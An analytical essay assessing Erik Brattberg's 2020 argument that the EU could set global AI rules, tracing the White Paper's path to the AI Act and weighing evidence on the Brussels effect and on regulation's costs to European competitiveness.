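# Erik Brattberg on the EU as a global regulator of AI

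## Brattberg, the 2020 White Paper and the road to the AI Act

Erik Brattberg analyses European politics and relations between Europe and the United States. In *Europe and AI*, Brattberg, Csernatoni and Rugova (2020) argued that the European Union (EU) could help write the world's rules for artificial intelligence (AI) because its market is large and it was regulating early. They added that to lead in the technology, Europe would need investment, skilled people, data and a single digital market as well as rules.

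When the paper appeared in July 2020, Brattberg directed the Europe Program of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung's *Erik Brattberg*, a profile from his Carnegie years, lists AI among his subjects, along with disinformation, NATO and Europe's relations with China. The paper reflects these interests, treating AI as a field in which great powers compete and examining Europe's position in it.

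Dentons Global Advisors-ASG (2022), the consultancy better known as Albright Stonebridge Group, announced in January 2022 that Brattberg had joined as a senior vice president. DGA Group's *Erik Brattberg*, a later profile on the firm's site, describes him as an associate partner who advises global clients on European regulation and on entering new markets. Such clients have a stake in how the EU regulates, so the job is relevant to his later work; the 2020 paper predates it by eighteen months. He is also a nonresident senior fellow at the Atlantic Council, another Washington think tank, where his subjects include EU digital and technology policy.

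### What the 2020 paper asked and found

Brattberg and colleagues asked whether the strategies and funding of the EU and its member states were enough for Europe to benefit from AI. They compared Europe with the United States and China, reviewed the national strategies of seven countries (Czechia, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Sweden and the United Kingdom, which had just left the EU), and then assessed the EU's own policy. They judged competitiveness by market share, investment, innovation, and the strength of a country's regulatory and ethical frameworks.

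Europe invested between €2.4 billion and €3.2 billion in AI in 2016, compared with €6.5–9.7 billion in Asia and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America. The EU had 33 "unicorns", startups worth more than $1 billion, while the United States had 151 and China 83. Europe compared better on AI startups overall. A 2018 count found 769 there, or 22 percent of the world's total, which was twice China's 383 but well below the United States' 1,393. European researchers also had an excellent scientific reputation. Europe's weakness, according to the paper, was that these assets were scattered across national markets and that American or Chinese companies had bought many of its successful firms, including Skype and Shazam.

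Brattberg and his co-authors concluded that Europe trailed the United States and China on many of the key dimensions of competitiveness but led on regulation. In July 2020, however, the EU had no AI law. It had the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its privacy law, which had applied since 2018, as well as voluntary ethics guidelines and a consultation document. The Trump administration had issued ten principles for federal agencies that January, and its main worry was too much regulation. Europe led in the sense that it had started drafting rules earlier, and Brattberg and his co-authors hoped this would become a first-mover advantage, the influence or commercial benefit that comes from regulating before others do. Counting regulation as a kind of competitiveness also presumes that rules are an asset, which critics of EU policy dispute.

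### From ethics guidelines to a White Paper

EU policy on AI began with ethics. In June 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive body, appointed 52 experts from universities, business and civil society to advise it. Their *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, published in April 2019, defined trustworthy AI by three components. It should be lawful, meaning that it complies with existing law. It should be ethical, since law does not cover everything. And it should be robust, because a well-meant system can still do harm if it works badly. From there the experts derived seven requirements:

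- human agency and oversight, so that people can make their own informed decisions and step in when needed;
- technical robustness and safety, including resistance to attack;
- privacy and data governance;
- transparency, which covers both explaining a system's decisions and telling people that they are dealing with a machine;
- diversity, non-discrimination and fairness;
- societal and environmental well-being;
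- accountability, so that someone answers for the outcome.

The Commission took up all seven as part of what it called "human-centric AI", meaning AI that serves people and respects their rights. Following them was voluntary. Brattberg and colleagues called the guidelines a good first step but doubted that self-regulation would work any better for AI than it had for privacy. They wanted companies and governments to be legally accountable, so that people could challenge decisions that AI had helped to make.

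More than 350 organisations tested the checklist in the experts' guidelines in the second half of 2019. Drawing on their feedback, the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) reported that existing law already reflected a number of the guidelines' requirements, but in many sectors did not specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight. These findings also gave the Commission a reason to legislate and a rough list of what to cover.

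Before taking office as Commission president, Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation within her first hundred days. On 19 February 2020, within that period, the Commission instead published the White Paper, which set out policy options and invited comment on them. The paper aimed to spread the use of AI through an "ecosystem of excellence" and to contain its risks through an "ecosystem of trust".

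The *ecosystem of excellence* was the half of the White Paper that dealt with spending. The Commission wanted to attract more than €20 billion of public and private investment in AI a year over the following decade, more than six times the upper estimate for 2016. It proposed testing centres, a "lighthouse" research centre to coordinate Europe's laboratories, a €100 million pilot fund to take stakes in young firms, and a programme to help public bodies buy AI, with healthcare among the first sectors. Part of this depended on an EU budget that governments had not yet agreed.

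The *ecosystem of trust* was the regulatory half of the White Paper, and the Commission justified it by pointing to specific gaps in existing law. General EU safety legislation applied to products and not to services, so a health or financial service that ran on AI fell outside it. Safety law also mainly covered products as they were when they went on sale, whereas software changes afterwards through updates or further learning. A person harmed by an opaque system might never get the evidence to prove it. Member states were also starting to take separate approaches. Denmark had a prototype data ethics seal, Malta had voluntary certification, and a German commission had called for five levels of regulation. A company selling across the EU could have faced a different regime in each country.

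### What the White Paper would have required

The Commission proposed mandatory requirements only for "high-risk" AI applications. An application would count as high-risk if it met two conditions. First, it had to belong to a sector where significant risks were likely. The law would set out a closed list of these sectors; the Commission's examples were healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector. Second, the particular use had to be risky too. A hospital's appointment-scheduling software would meet the first condition but not the second, because a flaw in it would not normally do enough damage to justify legislation.

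An AI application had to meet both parts to count as high-risk, with exceptions. The European Commission would always treat AI used for recruitment, or for decisions affecting workers' rights, as high-risk, whatever the sector. It would do the same for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Brattberg and colleagues noted that a possible ban on real-time facial recognition appeared in an earlier draft but not in the published version.

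High-risk systems would have to meet five kinds of requirements, plus special rules for biometric identification. Developers would have to train them on data broad and representative enough to avoid danger and unlawful discrimination. They would have to keep records of that data and of how they built and tested the system, so that an authority could trace a bad decision. They would also have to tell buyers what the system could and could not do. The system would have to be robust and accurate, or at least correctly indicate how accurate it was. Finally, a human would have to oversee it in a way that suited its use. For example, a person might approve each decision beforehand, review it afterwards, or have a button to stop the system.

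This is *ex ante* regulation, in which a product must meet the rules before anyone sells or uses it, as opposed to liability after harm. The White Paper therefore called for a "prior conformity assessment", which could include testing, inspection or certification and might cover the algorithms and training data. A system that failed might have to be retrained. These requirements would bind any company offering AI in the EU, wherever it was headquartered, which is one reason to expect EU rules to matter abroad.

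Existing law would continue to apply to AI applications that were not high-risk, and the only addition would be a voluntary label. A company could choose to meet the mandatory requirements, or a similar set, and advertise this with a quality mark. Once it opted in, the requirements would be binding. Brattberg and his co-authors welcomed the White Paper as a first step but complained that it did not define high risk clearly.

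### The road to law

The 2020 paper predates the AI Act and assesses the White Paper. The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, and Lawfare described the proposal as the first legal framework for AI. The proposal then went to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, to be amended and passed.

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, while the legislators were still negotiating. It fitted the draft badly, because both the White Paper and the 2021 proposal sorted AI by what people use it for, and a model that can write a poem, a contract or a diagnosis has no single use. In *Should the EU Pause its AI Act?*, Erixon cites Gabriele Mazzini, a scholar at the MIT Media Lab, as saying that the launch alarmed many in the EU. Erixon is not a neutral source, since he wants the Act scrapped, but the timing supports this account, because the legislators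 then added separate duties for general-purpose models that the Commission had not proposed. Every provider of such a model must document it, pass information to companies that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of the most powerful models must also test for and reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model belongs in that group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

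Parliament and Council reached a political deal in December 2023. According to Verfassungsblog's *Examining the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), fears that the German, French and Italian governments might still block it lasted until the member states' representatives voted for the final compromise on 2 February 2024. The EU formally adopted the Act that spring, as Smuha and Yeung note in *The European Union's AI Act*, and it entered into force in August.

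The AI Act has more risk tiers than the White Paper. Teichmann, in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, sets out four: unacceptable uses, which the Act prohibits; high-risk uses, which it regulates tightly; limited-risk uses, which carry transparency duties; and minimal-risk uses, which it mostly leaves alone. The Act also includes several outright bans, though the White Paper had proposed none. One covers real-time facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions, and partly revives an idea that the Commission dropped in 2020. The Act's underlying design still resembles the White Paper's. Kaminski and Selbst (2026), in *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act*, find Europe's product-safety regime at the Act's core, and the White Paper had already planned to fit AI into the checks that products undergo before sale.

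### One hiring tool under both texts

Software that a supermarket chain bought to rank job applicants might well not have counted as high-risk under the White Paper's two-part test, because retail was not among the sectors the Commission named. It would still have counted as high-risk under the exception for recruitment.

The Act reaches the same result more directly. It dropped the sector-and-use test and, for AI that is not part of an already regulated product, lists high-risk uses in an annex, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. The White Paper would "always" have treated these uses as high-risk, but the Act as it entered into force exempts a listed system if the provider can show that it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. A program that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify, but the ranking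 software would not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people.

Once the software is classed as high-risk, most of the requirements proposed in the White Paper apply to it. The Act requires suitable training data, technical documentation, automatic logs, instructions for the buyer, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. It adds a risk-management process that continues while the product is in use. The supermarket's duties include assigning competent people to oversee the software and telling applicants that it is being used. A rejected applicant can in some cases demand an explanation. The White Paper had suggested dividing obligations this way, giving each to whoever could best deal with the risk. If the vendor built its product on another company's large language model, that company is also covered by the Act's rules on general-purpose models, which nobody had planned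 in 2020.

The biggest retreat was over who assesses a product before sale. The European Commission had wanted an "objective" assessment and suggested that independent bodies designated by member states could carry it out. Under the Act, the vendor of hiring software assesses its own product and signs a declaration that it complies. Brookings' *Machines learn that Brussels writes the rules* had objected that, under the 2021 proposal, neither regulators nor the public would get to review these internal assessments. The final Act does let authorities demand the vendor's documentation, but unless they do, an applicant whom the software wrongly marks down depends on the vendor's own check.

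The two texts differ more sharply on the highest and lowest levels of risk. If the software also scored candidates' enthusiasm from their facial expressions, the Act would prohibit that use, because it bans inferring emotions in the workplace except for medical or safety reasons. The White Paper would have treated the software as high-risk. For low-risk systems, the Act drops the White Paper's voluntary quality label and only encourages companies to sign up to codes of conduct. None of the high-risk duties applied when the Act entered into force. The legislators had staggered them over several years, and Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026) reports that the EU has since revised the timetable through the "digital omnibus", a package to simplify its digital laws.

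## Whether EU rules on AI can become global rules

Brattberg and his colleagues argued that the EU's AI rules could become global standards, and urged the EU to aim for that. They reasoned that the EU had a large market and long experience of regulating it, had already shaped privacy rules in other countries through the GDPR, and was now moving first on AI.

In their recommendations they wrote that "the real race is for setting regulations, guidelines, and best practices", rather than for deploying AI. This fits poorly with the paper's long warnings about Europe's shortage of investment and startups. The claim is easier to defend as advice about where Europe had the best chance of winning. The commercial benefits of the first-mover advantage they hoped for depended on buyers coming to prefer AI that respected their rights.

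### The GDPR as a precedent

The EU's privacy rules spread partly through companies. Many of the world's websites now ask every visitor for consent to use cookies and personal data because this is simpler than running a separate process for Europeans, as Engler explains in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. This is the *de facto* Brussels effect, in which companies apply EU rules to what they sell elsewhere. In the *de jure* effect, other governments copy EU rules into law. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, gives California's privacy act of 2018 and Brazil's data protection law of 2020 as examples. The *de facto* effect can lead to the *de jure* effect, since a multinational that already follows EU rules everywhere has good reason to lobby against foreign laws that conflict with them.

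Both effects differ from the EU's legal reach over foreign companies, which Privacy Laws & Business' *EU AI Act* treats separately. An American company that follows the AI Act in France is only obeying the law there, but if it also follows the Act in Texas, where nobody requires it to, that is evidence of a de facto effect.

Brattberg and his co-authors warned that the comparison with the GDPR might not fully hold, because AI was still an emerging technology. Crum develops a similar point, that privacy was an old concern with established law behind it, whereas regulators of AI face harms that nobody can yet specify well. The arrival of ChatGPT halfway through the legislative process supports this. The GDPR also gave foreign governments a practical reason to imitate it, because countries with similar protections could more easily receive personal data from the EU, but the AI Act offers no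 comparable incentive.

### Bradford's five conditions

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" and set out the conditions under which it occurs. The first is a market too valuable for foreign companies to give up. The EU has about 450 million consumers, though critics point to its slow growth. In the Centre for European Reform's *If the "Brussels effect" fades in tech markets* (2025), Meyers replies that a market's value depends on how much it imports, and that the EU takes about 30 percent of the world's services imports. He adds that Meta earns 22 percent of its revenue in Europe and Apple 24 percent, although Apple's "Europe" segment also includes India, the Middle East and Africa. These figures cover more than AI, but they suggest that leaving Europe would be expensive for large technology companies.

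The regulator also needs the expertise and institutions to write detailed rules and enforce them. This looked like one of the EU's strengths in 2020 but now looks less secure. In June 2026 the EU delayed the Act's high-risk obligations. Morgan Lewis' *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026) attributes the changes to industry pressure and to concern that the EU would not publish the supporting guidance in time.

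Bradford's third condition is strictness. If EU rules are the toughest, a company that meets them has usually met everyone else's. The Act sets strict rules for high-risk uses and the most powerful general-purpose models, with fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover for the worst breaches. It requires little or nothing of most other AI, so another country could easily set stricter rules there.

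The rules must also apply to something that cannot escape them by moving, which Bradford calls an "inelastic" target. The Act meets this condition well because it covers foreign providers whose systems produce output that people use in the EU, so they cannot avoid it by moving an office or a data centre. Meyers adds that a manufacturer shut out of Europe can ship its goods elsewhere, while an online service that already reaches the whole world has no new market to turn to. Such a service can still decline to serve Europe, and some companies have done so.

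AI fits the last condition, "non-divisibility", least well. This condition holds when a company would find it difficult or expensive to make separate versions for different markets. Social networks are hard to divide because their value lies in connecting everyone. Crum argues that AI applications are more like plug-ins, which customers can swap, and that suppliers can easily adapt them to each market when building them into cars or medical devices. General-purpose models are harder to divide because few developers would pay to train a frontier model twice, but a developer can still switch features on or off by country.

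### One version, two versions or none

A simplified example with invented figures shows how a company might respond to EU rules. An American company sells software that ranks job applicants. Before the costs of dealing with those rules, it earns a profit of €10 million a year in the EU and €40 million elsewhere. To sell in the EU, it must pay to comply. It can keep a separate European version and pay for duplicate engineering and support. Or it can apply EU rules everywhere, which avoids that expense but makes the product slower and more expensive than its rivals outside the EU, so it loses sales there.

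| Invented figures, € million a year | Case A | Case B | Case C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying with EU rules | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Extra cost of keeping two versions | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Profit lost abroad if EU rules apply everywhere | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Total profit with one version | 46 | 42 | 36 |
| Total profit with two versions | 45 | 45 | 39 |
| Total profit after leaving the EU | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Best choice | One version | Two versions | Leave |

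In case A, the company would lose €1 million abroad by applying EU rules everywhere, less than the €2 million it would spend on a second version. It therefore sells one version, and people in Ohio get a product built to EU rules. In case B, the loss abroad rises to €5 million, so selling two versions is cheaper. In case C, compliance costs so much that the company would lose money in Europe either way, so it leaves the European market.

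Only case A produces a de facto Brussels effect. The size of the EU market affects whether the company stays, but not whether it then sells one version or two. The number of versions depends on the cost of a second version and the sales at risk abroad. The argument from market size therefore has a gap, because a large market can make companies obey EU rules in Europe without making them apply those rules anywhere else.

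Engler's examples from recruitment suggest that EU rules would spread further for some AI systems than for others. LinkedIn's algorithms learn from a single worldwide network of users, so splitting them by region would be difficult, and he expected EU rules to affect the whole platform. A vendor that builds screening tools for individual employers already makes different models for different jobs and languages. A separate European version costs it little extra, so it would probably follow the Act only where it had to. It might still extend some requirements to all its customers, such as automatic logging, which costs little to extend once built, but not human oversight, which costs money each time.

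### What forecasters expected

Engler published his forecast in 2022, when the Act was still a proposal. He expected it to clearly affect AI in products the EU already regulated, such as medical devices and industrial machinery, because factories save money by making one design. He also thought most websites would tell all their visitors when they were talking to a chatbot, since a notice costs almost nothing. Elsewhere he predicted limited influence, and he advised the EU to work with other governments rather than rely on being first.

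Siegmann and Anderljung were more confident. In GovAI's *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), they tentatively concluded that both kinds of effect were likely for parts of the Act. They thought the de facto effect was especially likely at large American technology companies with high-risk systems. In August 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* likewise predicted that large American companies would stay in Europe and generally comply with the Act even in their American operations.

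The forecasters disagreed mainly about how easily companies could separate their European business, and nobody can yet settle this for products like hiring software because the high-risk rules have been delayed. Analysts also disagree about technical standards, the detailed specifications that companies will use to show that they comply. Meyers counts these in the EU's favour, noting that 81 percent of the standards from CENELEC, one of its standards bodies, are identical to global ones. Engler expected foreign companies and governments to shape Europe's rules through these close ties between European and global standards. Both can be right, because identical standards make it easier for a company to sell one version worldwide but do not show that Brussels wrote them.

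### Laws outside the EU

The de jure effect was weak in 2025, the period Bologa describes in an article for CEPA, a Washington think tank. Peru had two AI laws that followed the EU's outline, but analysts doubted that it could enforce them. In late 2024, Brazil's Senate had approved a bill with several levels of risk, but industry opposition had weakened some of its high-risk provisions and the lower house had yet to vote. Bologa also listed Canada among the countries drafting similar laws, but its bill had lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025.

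South Korea's AI Basic Act, passed in December 2024, borrows the EU's vocabulary of risk and transparency but not its heavy checks before sale. Developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with a ministry, and fines are capped at 30 million won, or about €21,000. Norway is adopting the AI Act itself, but this is not voluntary imitation, because members of the European Economic Area are bound by treaty to take on single-market law.

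The United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Japan preferred lighter approaches, such as guidance for particular sectors or voluntary frameworks. Switzerland chose to adjust its existing laws to fit a separate AI treaty from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states. The United States moved towards less regulation under Donald Trump.

Bologa gives several reasons for this reluctance: the Act is complicated, it came before international talks on AI had produced common rules, it makes companies pay for compliance before they have sold anything, and many governments see more to gain from AI than to fear. Mok adds in *Is There Still a Brussels Effect for Artificial Intelligence?* that countries now want their own AI companies and models trained on their own languages and cultures. A government trying to build an AI industry has less reason to adopt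 strict foreign rules than one that is mainly regulating American platforms.

There is some evidence that the Act is influencing lawmakers outside the EU. Privacy Laws & Business cites Chile's legislature as an example of one following the Act to a significant extent. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), which wants developing countries to write their own, more flexible rules, complains that the Act is becoming a global reference point. This complaint suggests that drafters elsewhere are reading the Act, but they can consult it without copying it, and opponents of EU regulation have a reason to play up its reach.

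### What companies have done

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a voluntary way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and the French company Mistral signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Hajdari (2026), in *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules*, reports that the American companies signed in the hope of keeping their access to Europe.

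That motive makes the signatures better evidence of the EU's market power than of a Brussels effect. But some of the code's benefits are hard to confine to Europe. A developer that tests a model for dangerous capabilities to satisfy the EU has also tested the model it sells to Americans. Anyone can read the training data summaries that the Act requires. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) found 39 of these summaries a few days after the EU's enforcement powers began on 2 August, and estimated that another 20 models should have had one. The duty has produced new public information, but compliance was patchy even inside the EU's jurisdiction.

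Other companies have kept products out of Europe or made special versions for it. The FII Institute (2026), a Saudi-based foundation, reported in an opinion piece that the largest provider of open-source models held back EU releases in 2024 and 2025 for fear of regulatory risk. Apple delayed its AI features in the EU, but it blamed the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, and began releasing them there in spring 2025. Meta responded to the GDPR by offering paid, ad-free versions of Facebook and Instagram, but only in Europe. So even the GDPR, which inspired the hopes for the AI Act, did not always lead companies to sell one version everywhere. Meyers suggests that companies confine a change to Europe when they expect customers to dislike it.

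*Responsible AI in practice* (2026), by the Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO, has the broadest data on companies, covering public disclosures by 2,972 companies in 11 sectors. Of these, 13 percent said they aligned their AI strategy with a formal governance framework, and 53 percent of that group cited the EU AI Act. That is about 7 percent of the whole sample, or roughly 200 companies.

Hajdari reports that, in the Foundation's analysis of the same data, 47 percent of the companies citing the Act have their headquarters outside the EU. That works out to fewer than 100 companies, or about 3 percent of the sample. American companies make up 35 percent of this group, the largest share of any country. Information technology companies account for nearly 40 percent of it, and communication and financial services for another 29 percent. The Foundation calls the effect visible but "not yet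 broad-based".

Hajdari also goes too far in writing that these foreign companies have no legal obligation to follow the Act. Many of them sell in the EU, where the Act binds them wherever their headquarters are. Companies can also cite the Act without applying it to customers in other countries. Only 12.4 percent of all the companies in the study reported a policy to ensure that a human oversees their AI systems, and 72 percent reported no impact assessment of any kind. *Is the EU AI Act reviving the Brussels Effect?*, an opinion article in The Brussels Times, treats the 47 percent figure as a sign of revival but concedes that "influence is not the same as impact". The figures show that some large foreign companies now refer to the Act, mostly in the industries with the most to lose in Europe, but not how many of those companies changed a product.

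### Whether other countries should copy the Act

Brattberg and his co-authors assumed that if EU rules spread, EU values would spread with them. Almada and Radu dispute this. According to Crum's summary of their 2024 argument, they accept that the Act could become a global standard but think it protects fundamental rights poorly because it relies on the methods of product-safety law. Those methods work better for harms that a manufacturer can test for, such as a brake that fails once in a million stops, than for discrimination, which may build up over thousands of small decisions that each look reasonable. A country that copied the Act's approach to hiring software would also copy a system in which vendors assess themselves.

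The EU had a legal reason to choose this design. Its treaties give it wide powers to regulate the single market but no general power to legislate on fundamental rights. Brazil and Canada face no such limit, so if they copied the Act closely, they would adopt a compromise they do not need. This objection is weaker if they copy only parts of the Act and add stronger rights of their own.

Crum doubts that other governments will copy the Act wholesale. He prefers the theory of "experimentalist governance", developed by the political scientists Charles Sabel and Jonathan Zeitlin, in which governments facing the same uncertain problem try different solutions, watch one another's results and borrow what works. On this view the Act is one experiment among several, and the EU should expect to learn from other countries as well as teach them. He points out that the Act leaves much of its detail to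 later standards and codes. It also combines two quite different systems, with national authorities mostly supervising high-risk uses and the Commission supervising general-purpose models, so other governments have no simple template to copy.

South Korea's selective borrowing fits Crum's account better than Bradford's. The EU's own revision of the Act in 2026 fits Crum's account less well than it might seem to, because the EU postponed the high-risk rules under industry pressure before it had any results from applying them. DLA Piper's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) stresses that the changes do not suspend the Act, but the high-risk rules are at its centre, and as an experiment they have not yet produced results that other governments can learn from.

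## Whether regulation helps or harms European competitiveness

Writing rules that other countries follow would not by itself help European companies sell AI, but Brattberg and colleagues thought regulation could also help sales by making European products more trusted than their rivals. They warned that too much regulation would raise costs and leave European developers short of data, but did not specify how much would be too much.

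### From rules to trust to sales

The optimistic argument is that rules make AI safer and more respectful of people's rights, so customers trust it and choose it over American or Chinese products, and European companies grow. Brattberg and colleagues attributed the boldest version to the European Commission, which thought "trustworthy AI" could be a "silver bullet" for catching up. They were more guarded, writing that a human-centric approach might give European products an advantage if the EU clarified it and backed it with legal certainty. They also acknowledged that its concepts might turn out to be "merely empty slogans".

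The first link holds where the law makes companies do something useful that they would otherwise skip, such as testing a diagnostic tool on a representative range of patients. The second is weaker, because the person who needs to trust an AI system is often not the one who buys it. An employer, for example, chooses the software that ranks job applicants, and may care more about price and speed than whether applicants can trust it. A hospital or a bank has more reason to pay for a trustworthy product, because it would have to answer for a bad decision.

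The weakest step in the argument is the claim that trust will increase European companies' sales. Every company that sells high-risk AI in the EU must meet the same rules and will put the same CE mark on its product. A compliant American product should therefore earn the same trust as a European one, unless buyers distrust it for a reason that EU product rules do not create, such as fear that a foreign government could access their data. European firms might learn the rules sooner, but the largest American companies can afford more lawyers.

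The advantage could be more real outside Europe. A European firm's product would meet EU rules there by default, while an American rival might sell a version that does not. This holds only if foreign companies do not apply EU rules worldwide. The stronger the de facto Brussels effect, the less European products stand out, so the two benefits hoped for in the 2020 paper partly conflict.

The cloud market gives some indication of whether strict privacy law leads buyers to choose European suppliers. Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold nearly 70 percent of the European market, while the largest European provider has 2 percent, according to *The EU's AI Power Play* (2025), which Csernatoni, one of Brattberg's 2020 co-authors, wrote alone. By then, the GDPR had applied for seven years. Cloud customers also weigh price and scale, and nobody knows what the shares would have been without the GDPR, but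 the law did not send most of them to European suppliers.

Berjon argues in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security* that people and businesses invest and trade more in markets where they can understand the rules and predict enforcement. On this view, Europe would benefit if good rules made buyers such as hospitals confident enough to use AI, even if foreign companies made it. This is a reasonable case for regulation, but it concerns adoption, and European developers would not necessarily gain an advantage over foreign ones.

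### What strict rules cost

Brattberg and colleagues worried most about data. Developers need large amounts of it to train AI, and the GDPR tightly restricts the use of personal data. They feared that early legal difficulties would also slow adoption, and that researchers would then move elsewhere, setting development back further. But they thought the GDPR could either handicap European developers or help them build products that consumers liked better, depending on how authorities interpreted and enforced it.

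Later research supports the worry about data. Demirer and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used seven years of records from a large cloud provider to compare European companies with similar American ones before and after the GDPR took effect. This design removes trends that affected both groups, such as falling storage prices. The European companies cut the data they stored by 26 percent and their data processing by 15 percent relative to the American ones. The researchers estimated that the GDPR had the same effect as a 20 percent rise in the cost of data. Some of this reduction was intended, since the law was supposed to stop companies from hoarding personal data. The study also covers business computing in general rather than AI.

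The GDPR also hurt innovation. Janssen and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play store between 2016 and 2019. They found that the GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the number of new ones fell by half. But developers worldwide sell through the store, so the result is better evidence of how much choice users lost than of whether European developers fell behind foreign ones.

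Only forecasts of the AI Act's economic effects are available, because its high-risk rules do not apply yet. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a critic of the Act, estimated that the Commission's proposal would cost the European economy €31 billion over five years and reduce AI investment by almost 20 percent. It estimated that a small company with one high-risk system would pay up to €400,000. These figures drew on a cost study that researchers at CEPS, a Brussels think tank, had prepared for the Commission, and the researchers objected to how the Center had used it. Their estimate that compliance would add 17 percent to costs applied only to high-risk systems at companies that did none of the required work already.

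The Commission's figures were much lower. It assumed an average high-risk system was worth €170,000 and estimated that meeting the requirements would cost €6,000–7,000 and verifying compliance another €3,000–7,500. Together that is 5 to 9 percent of the system's value. The €400,000 figure is higher mainly because it includes a quality management system, the set of internal procedures a provider must have. CEPS estimated that creating one from scratch would cost €193,000–330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it.

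A medical device maker will already have most of these procedures, while a startup selling hiring software may have none. The cost per customer also depends heavily on a company's size. If setting up the system costs €250,000, a vendor with five customers must recover €50,000 from each, while one with 500 customers must recover only €500. Even if the cost to the whole economy is modest, the Act could favour large companies over the startups that Europe wants more of. Both sides based their estimates on the 2021 draft, not the final Act.

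### The verdict on the White Paper

Brattberg and colleagues called the White Paper a positive step that set the tone, with a serious approach to public consultation. They also found it "short on substance and ethics", too reliant on legislation, and unclear about what counted as high-risk.

Elsewhere in their paper, they gave some support for the complaint about ethics, noting that the Commission had left out military AI and dropped the idea of banning real-time facial recognition. The complaint about substance is harder to defend because the White Paper set out several kinds of mandatory requirements and a check before sale.

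They were partly right about high risk. The White Paper proposed a two-part test of sector and use, and suggested signs of a risky use, such as legal effects on a person, a danger of injury, or consequences that people could not reasonably avoid. But the full list of sectors was to come later, and the Commission left room for further exceptions. Finance was not among the sectors it had named, so a bank that used AI to decide who got a loan could not tell whether the rules would cover it, even though it could see that the use had serious effects on people.

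This line remained hard to draw after the Act became law. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the part of the digital omnibus that amends the AI Act, rewrites the definition of a "safety component" because the 2024 wording was too unclear for providers to apply. The new definition excludes AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient.

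Brattberg and his co-authors called the White Paper both short on ethics and too legislative. Other critics took one side or the other. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation that investigates automated decisions, found it too weak, while Nigel Cory, then a trade analyst at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation in Washington, found it too strict. Much of this kind of disagreement is about whether it is worse to leave a harmful system off the high-risk list or to put a harmless one on it.

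### Self-regulation for low-risk AI

Brattberg and colleagues also seem to contradict themselves on self-regulation. They doubted it would work, given its record on privacy, yet advised the EU to "tread lightly" on low-risk AI and perhaps let companies regulate themselves.

Sorting AI by risk removes much of the conflict between regulation and competitiveness. A music app that recommends bad songs does little harm, and consumer and privacy law still apply to it, so mandatory checks would cost more than the harm they prevented. But sorting does not help much with privacy, an example Brattberg and his co-authors use themselves. The harm there built up through many small acts of tracking, each of which a regulator might have rated low-risk. Sorting also requires a clear line between high and low risk, which they said the White Paper lacked.

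The AI Act lets companies decide whether a listed product qualifies for the exemption, and the omnibus keeps this arrangement. A company that claims the exemption must still document its reasoning, register the product and show its assessment to authorities on request, although registration now requires less information.

A second tension, harder to resolve, is that Brattberg and his co-authors wanted companies to be legally accountable but criticised the White Paper for being too legislative, "particularly" about high-risk AI, where the case for law is strongest. They may have preferred liability after harm to checks beforehand, since they warned that *ex ante* rules were difficult to get right and could stifle innovation. But under liability, the victim must still prove what an opaque system did. The Commission later proposed a directive to make such claims easier and then shelved it, a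 decision that Csernatoni counts as part of the EU's turn towards deregulation.

### Capital, markets and computing power

Brattberg and colleagues concluded that, however strict the rules are, "regulation alone cannot be the main strategy". Europe also had to protect its research base, support startups, get governments to adopt AI early and digitise the rest of its economy. Above all, they wanted it to complete the digital single market, in which a company could sell online and move data across the EU as easily as within one country. A startup in Lyon that has to adapt to different rules in Germany and Poland has legal costs that a startup in Ohio avoids, which leaves it less money for engineers.

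Regulation can help European companies compete, because a single EU law costs less to follow than 27 national ones. But passing laws is not enough to unify the market. By February 2019 the EU institutions had agreed on 28 of the 30 bills in the 2015 single-market strategy, yet Brattberg and his co-authors still thought the market was badly fragmented.

The timing of Europe's investment gap supports their view that regulation was not the main problem. North America was already investing five to six times as much in AI as Europe in 2016, two years before the GDPR applied and eight before the AI Act entered into force. The gap then appears to have grown. Csernatoni cites figures from the 2024 report on European competitiveness by Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank. They put venture capital investment in AI in 2023 at $68 billion in the United States, $15 billion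 in China and $8 billion in the EU, which means the United States invested more than eight times as much as the EU. The two comparisons use different measures, and the later one leaves out Britain, so they cannot show how much the gap widened or whether the GDPR contributed.

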